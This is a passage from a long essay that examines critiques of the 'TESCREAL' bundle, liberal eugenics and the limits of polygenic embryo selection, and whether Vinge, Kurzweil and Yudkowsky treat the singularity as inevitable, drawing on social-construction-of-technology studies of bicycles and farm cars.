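Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the term "TESCREAL" can help outsiders follow Silicon Valley's arguments. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will become strange very soon and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant, though nobody could predict an American's vote from their belief in elections. Brennan complains that Torres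 treats people who share some premises as followers of a single ideology, even though an effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

Torres recognises the split between "accelerationists" and "doomers", and Gebru calls utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin. She points out that Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in AI research and soon afterwards announced his own AI company. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but it does not apply to people who call for a halt and build no AI themselves. If the same ideas lead one person to speed up AI development and another to campaign for a ban, the ideas alone cannot explain the speed of development.

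Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres anticipated this, and wrote that the ideologies drive the race even though many participants do not hold them. That is possible, since a founder can set a goal that employees pursue for a salary. But the bundle explains why a few people started these companies much better than why so many people now keep them going. Once customers are paying for AI and governments want it for their armies, companies have reasons to continue even if every founder loses interest in posthumans.

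### Liberal eugenics and the duty to choose the best child

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres calls transhumanism "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, specifically liberal eugenics. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended liberal eugenics in a 1998 essay and later in a book. He argued that the old eugenicists imposed one ideal of a good human being on everyone, whereas a liberal state should let parents follow their own ideals while making sure they are well informed and do not harm their children. Agar reasoned that if parents are allowed to produce a trait by changing a child's surroundings, for example through music lessons, they should also be allowed to produce it by changing the child's genes.

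Agar defends liberal eugenics, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued against radical enhancement, with Kurzweil and Bostrom among his targets. He held that people who became vastly different from other humans would lose much of what they had reason to value. A person can therefore support liberal eugenics and oppose the singularity. Transhumanists, in turn, can limit themselves to enhancing consenting adults.

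Julian Savulescu went further than Agar in a 2001 paper on what he called procreative beneficence. He argued that people choosing between possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. If tests showed that one of a couple's two embryos was likely to develop asthma, Savulescu thought the couple had a moral reason to choose the other. He applied the same reasoning to genes for intelligence, even if selecting for them increased inequality. He thought other people could try to persuade the couple but should not force them.

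Agar gives parents a permission, which they can ignore. A duty changes what voluntary choice means, because it gives other people grounds for criticising parents who ignore it.

Embryo selection also does not improve any child, because parents who reject the asthmatic embryo have a different baby instead. Music lessons benefit the daughter who takes them, so Agar's comparison fits gene editing better than embryo selection.

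Disability-rights scholars doubt that the absence of compulsion is enough to keep a practice from being eugenics. Adrienne Asch argued that prospective parents who reject an embryo or fetus because of a disability let one trait stand for a whole person, and that many of the hardships they fear come from inaccessible buildings, poor services and prejudice. The sociologist Troy Duster warned in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) that eugenics could return through medical screening, without anyone passing a eugenic law.

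Social pressure to screen could build in stages. At first a few parents screen for a condition. As more do so, doctors begin to offer the test routinely, and people start to blame parents for having an affected child. With fewer affected people, there is less support for the services they need, so their lives become harder, which gives later parents a stronger reason to screen. Although each couple chooses freely, together they produce something like the population that the sterilisation laws were meant to produce.

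An important difference remains, because a woman who faces disapproval can still have her baby, unlike the women Virginia sterilised. How much this difference matters depends on the consequences of refusing, which a society can change. Parents are much freer to decline a test if they will get the same medical care, schooling and financial help as anyone else than if they must pay for the consequences themselves.

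Competition is another source of pressure. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that embryo-screening companies such as Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. This competition can also defeat its own purpose, because if every applicant to a university gained five IQ points, the same number would get in. Better health is different because a child benefits from it no matter how healthy her classmates are.

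### How much embryo selection can do

Embryo selection is the best current test of these arguments because parents can already buy it. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and transfers an embryo to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene, such as sickle cell anaemia, and for missing or extra chromosomes. No single gene has a comparable effect on ordinary differences in height or intelligence, so companies add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score and rank the embryos by it.

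The expected benefit from choosing the top-ranked embryo, compared with choosing one at random, is

expected gain = M × r × s

M is the average distance of the highest of n random draws above the mean, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the score and the real genetic differences among the embryos, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The spread of those genetic differences among siblings is s.

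For IQ, the standard deviation in the population is 15 points. Suppose that genes account for half of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. About half of that genetic variance lies between siblings and the other half between families, so s is 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 7.5 points. With ten embryos, M is 1.54. A perfect predictor would therefore give an expected gain of

1.54 × 1 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points.

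No such predictor exists. A more realistic one might account for 8 per cent of the variance in IQ across a population. Since genes account for 50 per cent in this example, its accuracy is √(0.08/0.5), or 0.4, and the expected gain is

1.54 × 0.4 × 7.5 = 4.6 IQ points.

| Embryos | M | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
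| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |

Each additional embryo adds less benefit. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about three points with the realistic predictor, and few IVF patients have even ten usable embryos. A better predictor would help much more.

For comparison, *Non-invasive prenatal testing for ‘non-medical’ traits*, an ethics paper, mentions a small missing piece of chromosome 15 that lowers IQ by an average of 4.3 points, which it describes as too little to count as a clinical problem. The gain from choosing the top-ranked embryo is also only an average. Under the same assumptions, a child from that embryo would outscore a child from one of the others only about six times in ten, because the predictor misses most of the genetic differences and all of the other influences on IQ.

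Even this is optimistic, because part of a polygenic score's accuracy across a population comes from differences between families, such as parents' education, which cannot help anyone choose between sibling embryos. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. And the best-ranked embryo may not lead to a birth.

Ehud Karavani and colleagues made the first careful estimate in 2019. With the scores then available, they put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height. They also examined large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found that discarding only the embryos at very high risk of a disease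 would reduce a child's risk very little, whereas choosing the embryo with the lowest risk could reduce it substantially.

### What companies now sell

Companies now advertise much larger numbers. Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (November 2026). The company's slogan, quoted in Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026), is "Have your best baby", which comes close to summarizing Savulescu's paper.

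A customer could easily misread the figure of 14.3 points. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, the top embryo is only about seven points above the average one, which lies roughly halfway between them. In the example above, a gap of that size would require an accuracy of 0.62, from a score that accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in IQ. If 14.3 points were instead the gain over the average embryo, a perfect predictor could not deliver it in the same example. Reaching it would require genes to account for nearly 80 per cent of the variance and the score to capture almost all of their effect.

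IQ is one of many traits for which companies offer embryo screening. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, and hair and eye colour. Specialists are much less confident about the polygenic predictions. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a recent review, notes that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, but that scientists are divided.

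The link to the singularitarians through investors is easier to document than any inheritance from Huxley. Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, backs Nucleus, and Thiel was an early donor to the Singularity Institute. Cockerell (2026), in *‘A hotbed of eugenics’*, reports that Thiel, Altman and others have funded companies that edit genes or select embryos, and that some founders openly call their work "liberal eugenics". She also notes that Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, was a centre of eugenic thought in the early twentieth century under its president, David Starr Jordan.

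Thiel has put money into both better babies and superhuman machines, so one person can want both, but neither project depends on the other. A baby selected in 2026 will be nineteen in 2045, the year for which Kurzweil predicts the singularity, and might be a few IQ points cleverer than a sibling would have been. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to wait for selected children to grow up.

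### Who decides what counts as an improvement

The review of embryo screening lists skin tone among the traits that a polygenic score can cover. Such a score can be used to sort embryos from lightest to darkest, but nothing in the genes makes lighter or darker skin better. Parents who prefer one learned that preference from the people around them and, in many countries, from a long history of racism.

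People agree more about disease, though not completely. In 2002 a deaf American couple were widely criticized for choosing a deaf sperm donor because they wanted a deaf child. The couple saw deafness as a culture, while their critics saw it as a disability. Agar's principle that parents may follow their own ideals partly supports their choice. Whether it meets Savulescu's duty depends on whether a deaf child can expect as good a life as a hearing one. That depends partly on how many people can sign and whether schools and employers accommodate deaf people.

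A company can predict scores on particular tests, or years of education, but not intelligence in general, because researchers have those figures for large numbers of people. Schools and employers decide how much such scores matter, so intelligence may not be as safe a choice as its usefulness in almost everything suggests.

D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, argues that editing embryos tightens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution, and that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Selecting embryos can tighten the loop too. In a society where high test scores lead to much better jobs, parents have a strong reason to select for them, and companies to develop predictors. If those children grow up to run the schools and set the salaries, they may value test scores even more. If people with ordinary scores could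 also live well, demand for the predictors would be weaker, even without a ban.

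## Whether singularitarian texts leave out people's influence on technology

Embryo tests influence which children are born, and the wishes of parents, schools and employers influence which tests companies develop. Critics say that singularitarians describe only the first kind of influence, that of technology on people. Readers can check this charge against the texts of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who all wrote about fate, choice and regulation.

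### What the critics object to

In *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), the political theorist Langdon Winner noticed that writers about the coming century kept describing technology as an unstoppable force. His examples include the economist Lester Thurow, who compared technological change to a "tectonic force", and Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, who listed twelve "laws" of the digital era. A Forbes reporter feared that tracking devices might make everyone slaves of the state, but she concluded "Let the chips fall where they may" and did not ask for new laws.

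Winner replied that historians and sociologists who study how technologies develop find engineers, company planners and interest groups making choices and fighting over them, rather than any such forces. He thought predictions of inevitability were popular because forecasters earned lecture fees from them and audiences found it comforting to think the future was already decided. But people who believe this may stop taking part in decisions about technology in their own schools, clinics and workplaces, and a trend that everyone considers inescapable will probably become so. None of Winner's examples came from singularitarians, though his 2002 essay "Are Humans Obsolete?" discussed people who predicted a posthuman future.

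The futurist Jamais Cascio (2011) made a similar argument against Kurzweil by name in *Not Giving Up*. His main point was that people and their tools have shaped each other for hundreds of thousands of years. He recalled a radio debate with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted humanity to abandon some research because its products might wipe everyone out. Joy was predicting all-powerful machines within a generation, but both men's phone lines kept dropping, more than a century after the telephone was invented. Cascio objected that Joy, who expected disaster, and Kurzweil, who expected transcendence, both "tell us to give up".

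This is a little unfair to Joy, since anyone who calls for an end to research must believe that people can end it. Cascio partly admits this when he says such writers leave people one choice, whether to slam on the brakes, with no guarantee that the brakes will work.

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the journalist Joel Garreau called Kurzweil's future the Heaven Scenario, Joy's the Hell Scenario, and the critics' alternative Prevail. In Prevail, "the future is not predetermined", and human values shape it through many setbacks and reversals. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, Garreau (2015) called the Heaven and Hell scenarios "technodeterministic stories" because both project the smooth curve of Moore's law onto the future of the human race, one upwards and the other downwards.

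Garreau's evidence for Prevail is that humanity has escaped dangers before. In the 1950s, hardly anyone would have bet on seventy years without another nuclear attack. Joy attributes this to luck, and Garreau answers that a species lucky for millennia must be doing something right. But any species that survives to examine its history will find escapes in it, even if they were all luck. Garreau's better test is whether people's ability to organise themselves is growing as fast as their technology. If it is, they have a chance of keeping up. He thought websites such as Wikipedia and eBay, where millions of people cooperate without a leader, were encouraging signs.

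Bostrom reviewed the book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind* and complained that Garreau had not separated his scenarios carefully. It was unclear whether they were meant as distinct possibilities. For example, people might choose wisely at every stage and end up with superintelligent machines and very long lives, which would fit both the Prevail and Heaven scenarios.

### Lanier and Vaccari

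Garreau's main spokesman for Prevail is Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. In *Prevail*, the chapter about him, Lanier accepts that computer chips improve exponentially but doubts that their effects on society follow the same curve. Many of the things that matter, he says, have no unit of measurement. His example is the United States Constitution, which must be very sophisticated to have worked since the days of horse-drawn carriages, though no one could say how sophisticated. He also agrees with Kurzweil that people are unlikely to stop radical change by wishing it away.

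In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000) attacked what he called cybernetic totalism, the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that computers will soon take charge of life and matter. He compared its "doctrine of historical predestination" with Marxism's. In his reply, *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, Kurzweil accepted at least one of Lanier's six objections, the one about the importance of subjective experience.

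Some of Lanier's arguments are weaker now than when he made them. He argued that faster chips do not produce better software, and that people had shown no sign of being able to write a program that could design its own successors. AI agents now do much of the research at the companies that build them. His argument about users has held up better. He pointed out that Americans borrow money they don't need because a credit-rating program rewards people who borrow. The program then seems clever because they have changed their behaviour to suit it. Lanier told Garreau that whenever a piece of software changes, its users probably change more than the software does.

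The best-known opponent of Kurzweil's determinism writes mostly about how technology changes people. He thinks users could refuse to adapt to machines, and that they adapt partly because they believe the machines are intelligent.

In *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari (2020) treats the singularity as a myth, a story about where humanity is going and how people ought to behave in the meantime. He traces its view of technology to the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that technology had become a single system that grows by its own rules and escapes human control. Ellul meant this as a warning, but in Vaccari's account, Silicon Valley kept the theory and expects a good outcome.

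Vaccari says the myth encourages "hopeful passivity" in everyone except a few powerful actors. It presents technical progress as spontaneous, although a few people, mostly men, direct it for profit. It also treats the entrepreneur as a hero. If technology causes all other change, then whoever brings a new technology to market changes the course of history, which contradicts the idea that technology advances by itself. Vaccari takes his evidence from Kurzweil, Kelly and Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist politician who called merging with machines "the obvious destiny of our species". None of the three was one of Yudkowsky's activists, who viewed passivity differently.

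Another criticism is that people and technology shape each other, so an account that stresses only one direction of influence is incomplete. An engineer who designs a phone app, for example, grew up with phones, among friends who used them, in a society that industry had been reorganising for two centuries. Her choices shape technology, but technology has already influenced which options occur to her. Writers who stress only human decisions overlook that influence as easily as determinists overlook the engineer's, so the objection applies to Winner as much as to Kurzweil.

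### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When critics call singularitarians determinists, they may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Technology develops by its own logic, whatever people intend.
2. Nobody can prevent the singularity.
3. Technology affects society, but society does not affect technology.

A writer can hold one of these views without the others. Suppose two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road, and each owner undercuts the other until both are selling at little more than cost, which neither wanted. The result was close to inevitable, but it came entirely from what the owners and their customers did, not from any inner logic of petrol. Someone could likewise think that what people do makes the singularity unavoidable. Technology might also follow a logic of its own that leads to a dead end instead of a singularity.

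Winner argues mainly against the first two claims. Cascio's remark that people and tools evolve together contradicts the third. Segerstrale, in *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature*, adds that neither determinism nor a belief in human choice goes naturally with optimism or pessimism, so a writer's hopes are a poor guide to which view he holds.

Wording is also a poor guide to whether a text leaves out people's influence on technology, because almost everyone describes technology as doing things, including people who want to regulate it. Vaccari collects phrases such as "Technology will change the way we live" as signs that people regard technology as an independent power. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* makes a similar complaint about President Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which AI appears as a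 new thing acting on the public. But Biden also said in the address that "the people must govern".

Critics' summaries can also be more deterministic than the texts they summarize. Segerstrale quotes a Silicon Valley insider's account of the singularity, in which ordinary humans stay the same while technology becomes an "autonomous, self-transforming supercreature". Kurzweil, by contrast, expects humans to merge with their machines.

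### Vinge's competitive humans

Vinge makes the second claim most plainly of the three authors. Under the heading "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He also considered reasons it might not be possible. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that machines cannot think, and a few researchers suspected that a single brain cell does far more computing than most people assumed. If those researchers were right, the computers of the early 1990s might be ten billion times too weak, and Vinge accepted that a singularity might then never come.

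Vernor Vinge attributed the singularity partly to people, calling it a consequence of "the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". He also distrusted safety rules because he thought any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competitors would then prefer the more dangerous models. In his argument, buyers and rivals decide which machines survive, which is the kind of influence that critics say singularitarians forget.

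Vinge neglected the fact that competitors sometimes reach agreements. If every government were as frightened as he imagined and banned the research, only states that cheated or private groups that hid could continue it. Vinge did not explain why frightened governments could not catch them. He treated competitiveness as a fixed part of human nature, although laws and treaties affect how hard companies and countries compete, and over what.

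The third claim fits him least. In the second half of his essay, he recommended enhancing human intelligence with computers and listed projects that depend on users. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and machines. He thought programs that advised managers were too much like oracles, and he wanted users to guide the programs as much as the programs informed them. He believed computer systems would already be collapsing under their own complexity without the help people gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He even warned, as Winner might have, that if politicians used software for running meetings, it would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

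However, Vinge proposed these projects as another way to reach the singularity. His users help decide how humanity reaches it, and he never suggests that they might prefer not to. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer than building an AI, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay, after an early reader pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

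### Kurzweil on destiny

Kurzweil sounds the most like a fatalist. In passages Vaccari quotes from *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the spread of intelligence beyond Earth as "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe", and says that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, including technology. Yet in the same book he promises that people "will gain power over our fates" and will control their own mortality.

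These statements are compatible because they are about different kinds of power. Kurzweil expects people to decide how long they live and what sort of body they have, but he says much less about people deciding how technology develops.

Kurzweil described each point on his curves as the product of human innovation and competition, so he does not believe that technology advances without people. He thinks individual decisions cancel out. A life insurer can forecast fairly well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and Kurzweil thinks he can forecast computing power without knowing which company will supply it.

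The insurer's method works as long as customers die for unrelated reasons. In an epidemic, many die for the same reason and the forecast fails. Kurzweil's forecasts have the same weakness. If one company gives up, a rival can take its place, but a treaty, a financial crash or a widespread change of mind would affect all the companies at once. Kurzweil's reply that others will carry on applies only to people acting alone, but people have the most influence on technology when they act together.

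Kurzweil discussed collective action in *The Singularity Is Near*. He rejected a broad ban on dangerous technologies, which he thought only a totalitarian state could enforce, but he supported "fine-grained relinquishment". For example, he wanted nanotechnologists to agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. This counts against the critics, because he expected people to leave a possible technology unbuilt. However, he reserved such restraint for particular dangers and did not think it would change the overall trend.

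### Yudkowsky on action and suppression

Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that the singularity was fated, so the critics' charge is wrong about him on this point. In the *Principles*, he used "destiny" for whatever would happen "regardless of what we do", and said that the singularity was different because people would have to make it happen. He called the singularity "a possible outcome".

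He was more of a determinist about the long run. If humanity survived another thousand years, he thought, somebody would create a greater intelligence "no matter what safeguards are in place", and in a million years evolution would produce one anyway. But this leaves a great deal open in the present century. A government could delay AI by fifty years without contradicting the forecast, and with such a delay most people who are now middle-aged would die before learning the outcome.

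Yudkowsky objected to such a delay but didn't say it was impossible. He argued that it would allow deaths from old age and would be pointless, because later generations would face the same options. He also thought that a government would need so much force to impose a long delay that the research would move to secret laboratories, probably run by rogue states or terrorists. So he believed that governments can affect who builds a technology and how openly, but that they would make both worse.

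He had other reasons for opposing bans. Every technology has admirers who fear some other technology, so if futurists tried to suppress one another's favourites, they would leave the future to people who had thought about it less. Nobody knew which inventions depended on which, and AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. Finally, he thought fear of one technology would spread to others. If Congress passed a law on the safety of nanotechnology, he expected a law on every other advanced technology to follow.

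Yudkowsky wrote of the opponents of technology that if their "interminable regulations" had ever accomplished anything, "we don't know about it". Yet a few lines later he called public panic the single greatest danger to everyone, because it would lead to regulation, so he must have meant that regulation never accomplishes anything good. In this text a frightened public has plenty of influence on technology, and Yudkowsky wants to prevent the public from using it. His one exception was stopping the spread of nuclear weapons from country to country, which he fully supported, though he thought a country that refused to develop them in the first place would have been committing suicide.

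In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that the ideological differences between individual humans "wouldn't raise a blip", and compared the singularity to a tidal wave washing across a pond. He was discussing whether the singularity would spare some people and destroy others according to their beliefs or talents. He thought it would affect everyone alike, and that a friendly AI might respect every person's choices. Because the sentence is about people's fate after the singularity, it is weak evidence for the critics' claim that he ignored their influence beforehand. In his preface he predicted that everyone who took the singularity seriously would try to affect it as it approached, and that the result would be "a madhouse".

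### Builders, customers and citizens

A more precise charge is that these authors credit only the people who build technology with influence over it. The table shows what each author thought the different groups could do.

| Author | Builders | Users | Governments and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Choose the starting conditions | Guide programs and form teams with them | Cannot stop progress, and a ban only helps rivals |
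| Kurzweil, 2005 | Keep progress going, though others could replace any one of them | Gain longer lives and new abilities | Can rule out a few particular dangers |
| Yudkowsky, 2000–01 | Affect whether superintelligence arrives before a superweapon | Share whatever happens | Can delay research or drive it underground, but should not |

The criticism largely holds in this form, though Vinge's users are the main exception. None of the three expected public debate to improve technology, as it did when it led to seat belts in cars.

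A review in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, helps to explain why singularitarians and transhumanists face this charge even though they write so much about freedom. The reviewer, who dislikes transhumanism, discussed *Radical Evolution* and three similar books. He or she found that transhumanism's advocates leave each person free to refuse an enhancement such as a brain implant, but not to stop a neighbour from getting one. People then have choices as customers that they lack as citizens. When the advocates turn to what society might forbid, the reviewer noted, they say that somebody else will develop the technology anyway. Yudkowsky's Principle of Nonsuppression fits this description closely.

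Some people at the movement's own events made the same criticism. In 2007 Cascio spoke at the Singularity Summit, and IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, published his talk. He said software is "inherently political" because programmers build their choices and biases into it, often without noticing. Even when a program evolves by a process that nobody can follow, people have set the goal and decided what counts as progress. The first superintelligent machines would therefore carry the preferences of whoever made them, however much they later redesigned themselves.

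Cascio thought this was good news, since it gave people a way to influence the outcome, but he worried about who those people would be. He said talk of "friendly AI" would be meaningless if only "the few hundred of us in this room" decided what it meant. He wanted a public debate, and preferably open-source software that millions of people could inspect and improve. Yudkowsky had also briefly favoured open-source development. Cascio admitted he did not know how to make the singularity democratic, and that publishing the code would also help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

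In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky compared steering the future by suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". But he now asks governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

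## How users, firms and governments change a technology

Winner relied on historical research when he said that people argue and make choices at every stage of a technology's development. Much of that research uses a method that the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed in the 1980s, with the bicycle as their main example.

### How the bicycle got its shape

In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a very large front wheel, with the rider sitting above it, and a small wheel behind. People called it the Ordinary, and later the penny-farthing. A bigger front wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals, so racers wanted the largest one they could straddle. By the end of the century most bicycles had two wheels of similar size, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

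Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, describe technological development as variation followed by selection. Makers bring out rival designs, and the historian has to explain why some survive. They argue that hindsight distorts the bicycle's history into a series of improvements, each leading to the next. Several kinds of modified high-wheeler competed in the 1880s, and some sold commercially, though later histories treat them as amusing oddities. The same histories present Lawson's Bicyclette as an important step towards the modern machine, although it failed commercially.

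Studies of the social construction of technology begin by identifying "relevant social groups", whose members all see the object in the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists four for the Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle: producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists". The anti-cyclists did not buy bicycles, but they threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. Women mattered as a separate group because ideas about respectability kept most of them from riding. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church.

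Pinch and Bijker next show that the object meant different things to these groups, which they call interpretative flexibility. The Ordinary often threw its rider over the handlebars. Young men who rode for sport admired it as a "macho machine", while women and older men who wanted transport considered it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker argue that a fault is a problem only if some group sees it as one. The two views led to different designs, because racers wanted even larger wheels and cautious riders wanted to sit nearer the ground.

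Eventually the dispute ends and one design becomes the normal one, which is called closure. Course notes called *The Social Construction* describe two ways this can happen. Makers can simply advertise the problem as solved, or somebody can redefine the problem, as happened with the air tyre. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it at first. It was ugly and difficult to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Racers accepted it when it turned out to be faster, and after 1898 cyclists took the new design for granted.

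Physics also played a part. An air tyre's speed depends on rubber and roads, whatever any group thinks, but riders differ on whether speed is a good reason to choose a tyre. Klein and Kleinman explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that the approach assumes technical facts leave room for several workable designs, so the final one could have been different. The bicycle is good evidence for this, but much weaker evidence that people could have done without bicycles altogether, and many singularitarian forecasts are about whether a machine will exist rather than what form it will take.

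### Cars as farm engines

Pinch and Bijker studied a design that had not yet settled. In *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), the historian Ronald Kline and Pinch later asked what users could do to a settled design. They examined the car, whose basic form was fixed by about 1909, in the rural United States.

Many farmers at first called the car the "devil wagon", and saw rich city people in cars frighten horses and run over chickens. Some counties in Pennsylvania and West Virginia banned cars, and Vermont required someone to walk in front of each one with a red flag. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. Kline and Pinch think that if such resistance had succeeded, the car might have remained a short-distance vehicle for cities, with railways serving the countryside.

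It failed largely because manufacturers ran short of wealthy city customers and designed cars that farmers would buy. Ford's Model T, introduced in late 1908, was cheap, sat high enough to clear a rutted road and was easy to repair. By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 per cent of other households.

Farmers also found uses for the car that most manufacturers had not planned. In 1903 a Kansas farmer advised readers of a farm paper to raise the back axle on blocks and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others powered hay balers, cider presses and washing machines this way, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear his sheep. In 1915 a farmer in Maine used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

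Six of the seven manufacturers that answered a farm paper's survey in 1906 firmly opposed the practice, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gear that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. The differential wears out if one wheel spins in the air while the other stays still on the ground. Ford was more supportive at first, and for years its magazines printed stories of farmers doing their chores with the "universal car".

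Smaller companies sold kits for adapting cars. One $35 kit took power straight from the engine, without jacking up the car. Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies offering kits that turned a car into a tractor, at prices from $97.50 to $350.

By then Ford was planning a truck and a tractor. In 1916 it told dealers they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks, and in 1918 it warned that such changes would void an owner's warranty. A tractor manufacturers' association asked the government to prohibit the conversion kits. Cheaper tractors and trucks probably did more than any of these efforts to end the conversions, and by the early 1950s farmers had stopped using their cars as engines.

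Users changed what manufacturers made, though the effect is easy to exaggerate. Tractors existed before the kits did, and wartime demand helped produce better trucks. Kline and Pinch say only that companies developed the new machines "partly in response" to what farmers were doing. Farmers never got a car designed mainly as a farm engine, and the company with the most power over dealers and warranties had a large influence on the outcome.

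People can also influence a technology by refusing to use it as intended. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, found that many farm families opposed the government's electrification programme before the Second World War, or accepted electricity but bought fewer appliances than its promoters wanted. He argues that this resistance helped shape both the appliances and rural life. Companies also modified the telephone partly because of people who resisted it, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of a book of essays on users.

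### What co-production adds

Farm people also changed as they adapted the car. Farm men already repaired pumps and steam engines, and regarded skill with machines as part of being a man, so they were ready to take a car apart and use it for other work. Doing so strengthened the idea that machines were men's business. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had adapted a car this way, an independent farmer who used hers to pull a hay rake in 1918.

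The car also changed what families expected of women. It let one Ohio farmer's wife travel much further but did not relieve her of any of her usual work. She could put dinner in an insulated cooker, drive 41 miles to Cleveland to see her daughter and shop, and get home in time to serve a late supper.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, developed the idea of co-production in *States of Knowledge* (2004) to describe such changes. In her version, people's knowledge of the world, their technology and their society take shape together, and she pays particular attention to identities, institutions, language and how experts represent things. A historian who follows her cannot treat "farm men" as a fixed group that acts on the car from outside, because the car helps define who they are.

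Co-production corrects a weakness in the bicycle study, which explains the machine by its social groups but has less on where those groups came from. It also makes influence harder to measure, because if car and farmer change together, nobody can attribute, for example, 40 per cent of the result to the farmer. Scholars also disagree about whether machines should count as actors, the question that *Artifacts as Social Agents* (Brey, 2005) sets out to answer. Co-production is a good reason to reject a one-way account of technology and society, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how much to change a date.

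### Values built into machines

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that several designs usually work, so engineers must choose among them for other reasons, and they tend to choose what suits the people who pay them. Once the machine is in use, that choice looks technically necessary. Feenberg calls these built-in social requirements the "technical code", and thinks the public can contest and rewrite them.

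One of his examples is the machinery in nineteenth-century textile mills, which manufacturers built to the height of the children who worked there. An engineer of the time could have treated the children's height as a fact about the job. After reformers got children out of the factories, manufacturers built machines for adults, and nobody now considers a machine less efficient because it is too tall for children.

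Government regulation changed the design of steamboat boilers in the United States. Explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people there between 1816, when somebody first proposed regulation, and 1852, when effective rules came in. The rules required stronger boilers and inspections. Later engineers learned that a proper boiler has thick walls and a safety valve, though owners could have called the rules a sacrifice of efficiency for safety.

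Feenberg's examples counter a common defence of inevitability, that society must accept a technology's dangers or give up its benefits. Passengers got safer boilers without losing steamboats. But this took 36 years, during which boilers kept exploding. People who think that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and that its first accident might be too severe to recover from, will be more worried by the delay than reassured by the outcome.

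### Winner's objection

Winner rejected talk of inevitability, but he was also one of the constructivists' sharpest critics. In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), he complained that they explained in detail how technologies arise but paid little attention to what those technologies then did to people. He also thought that by focusing on the "relevant" groups they overlooked people who never had a say, and that their refusal to take sides gave citizens no help in judging the results.

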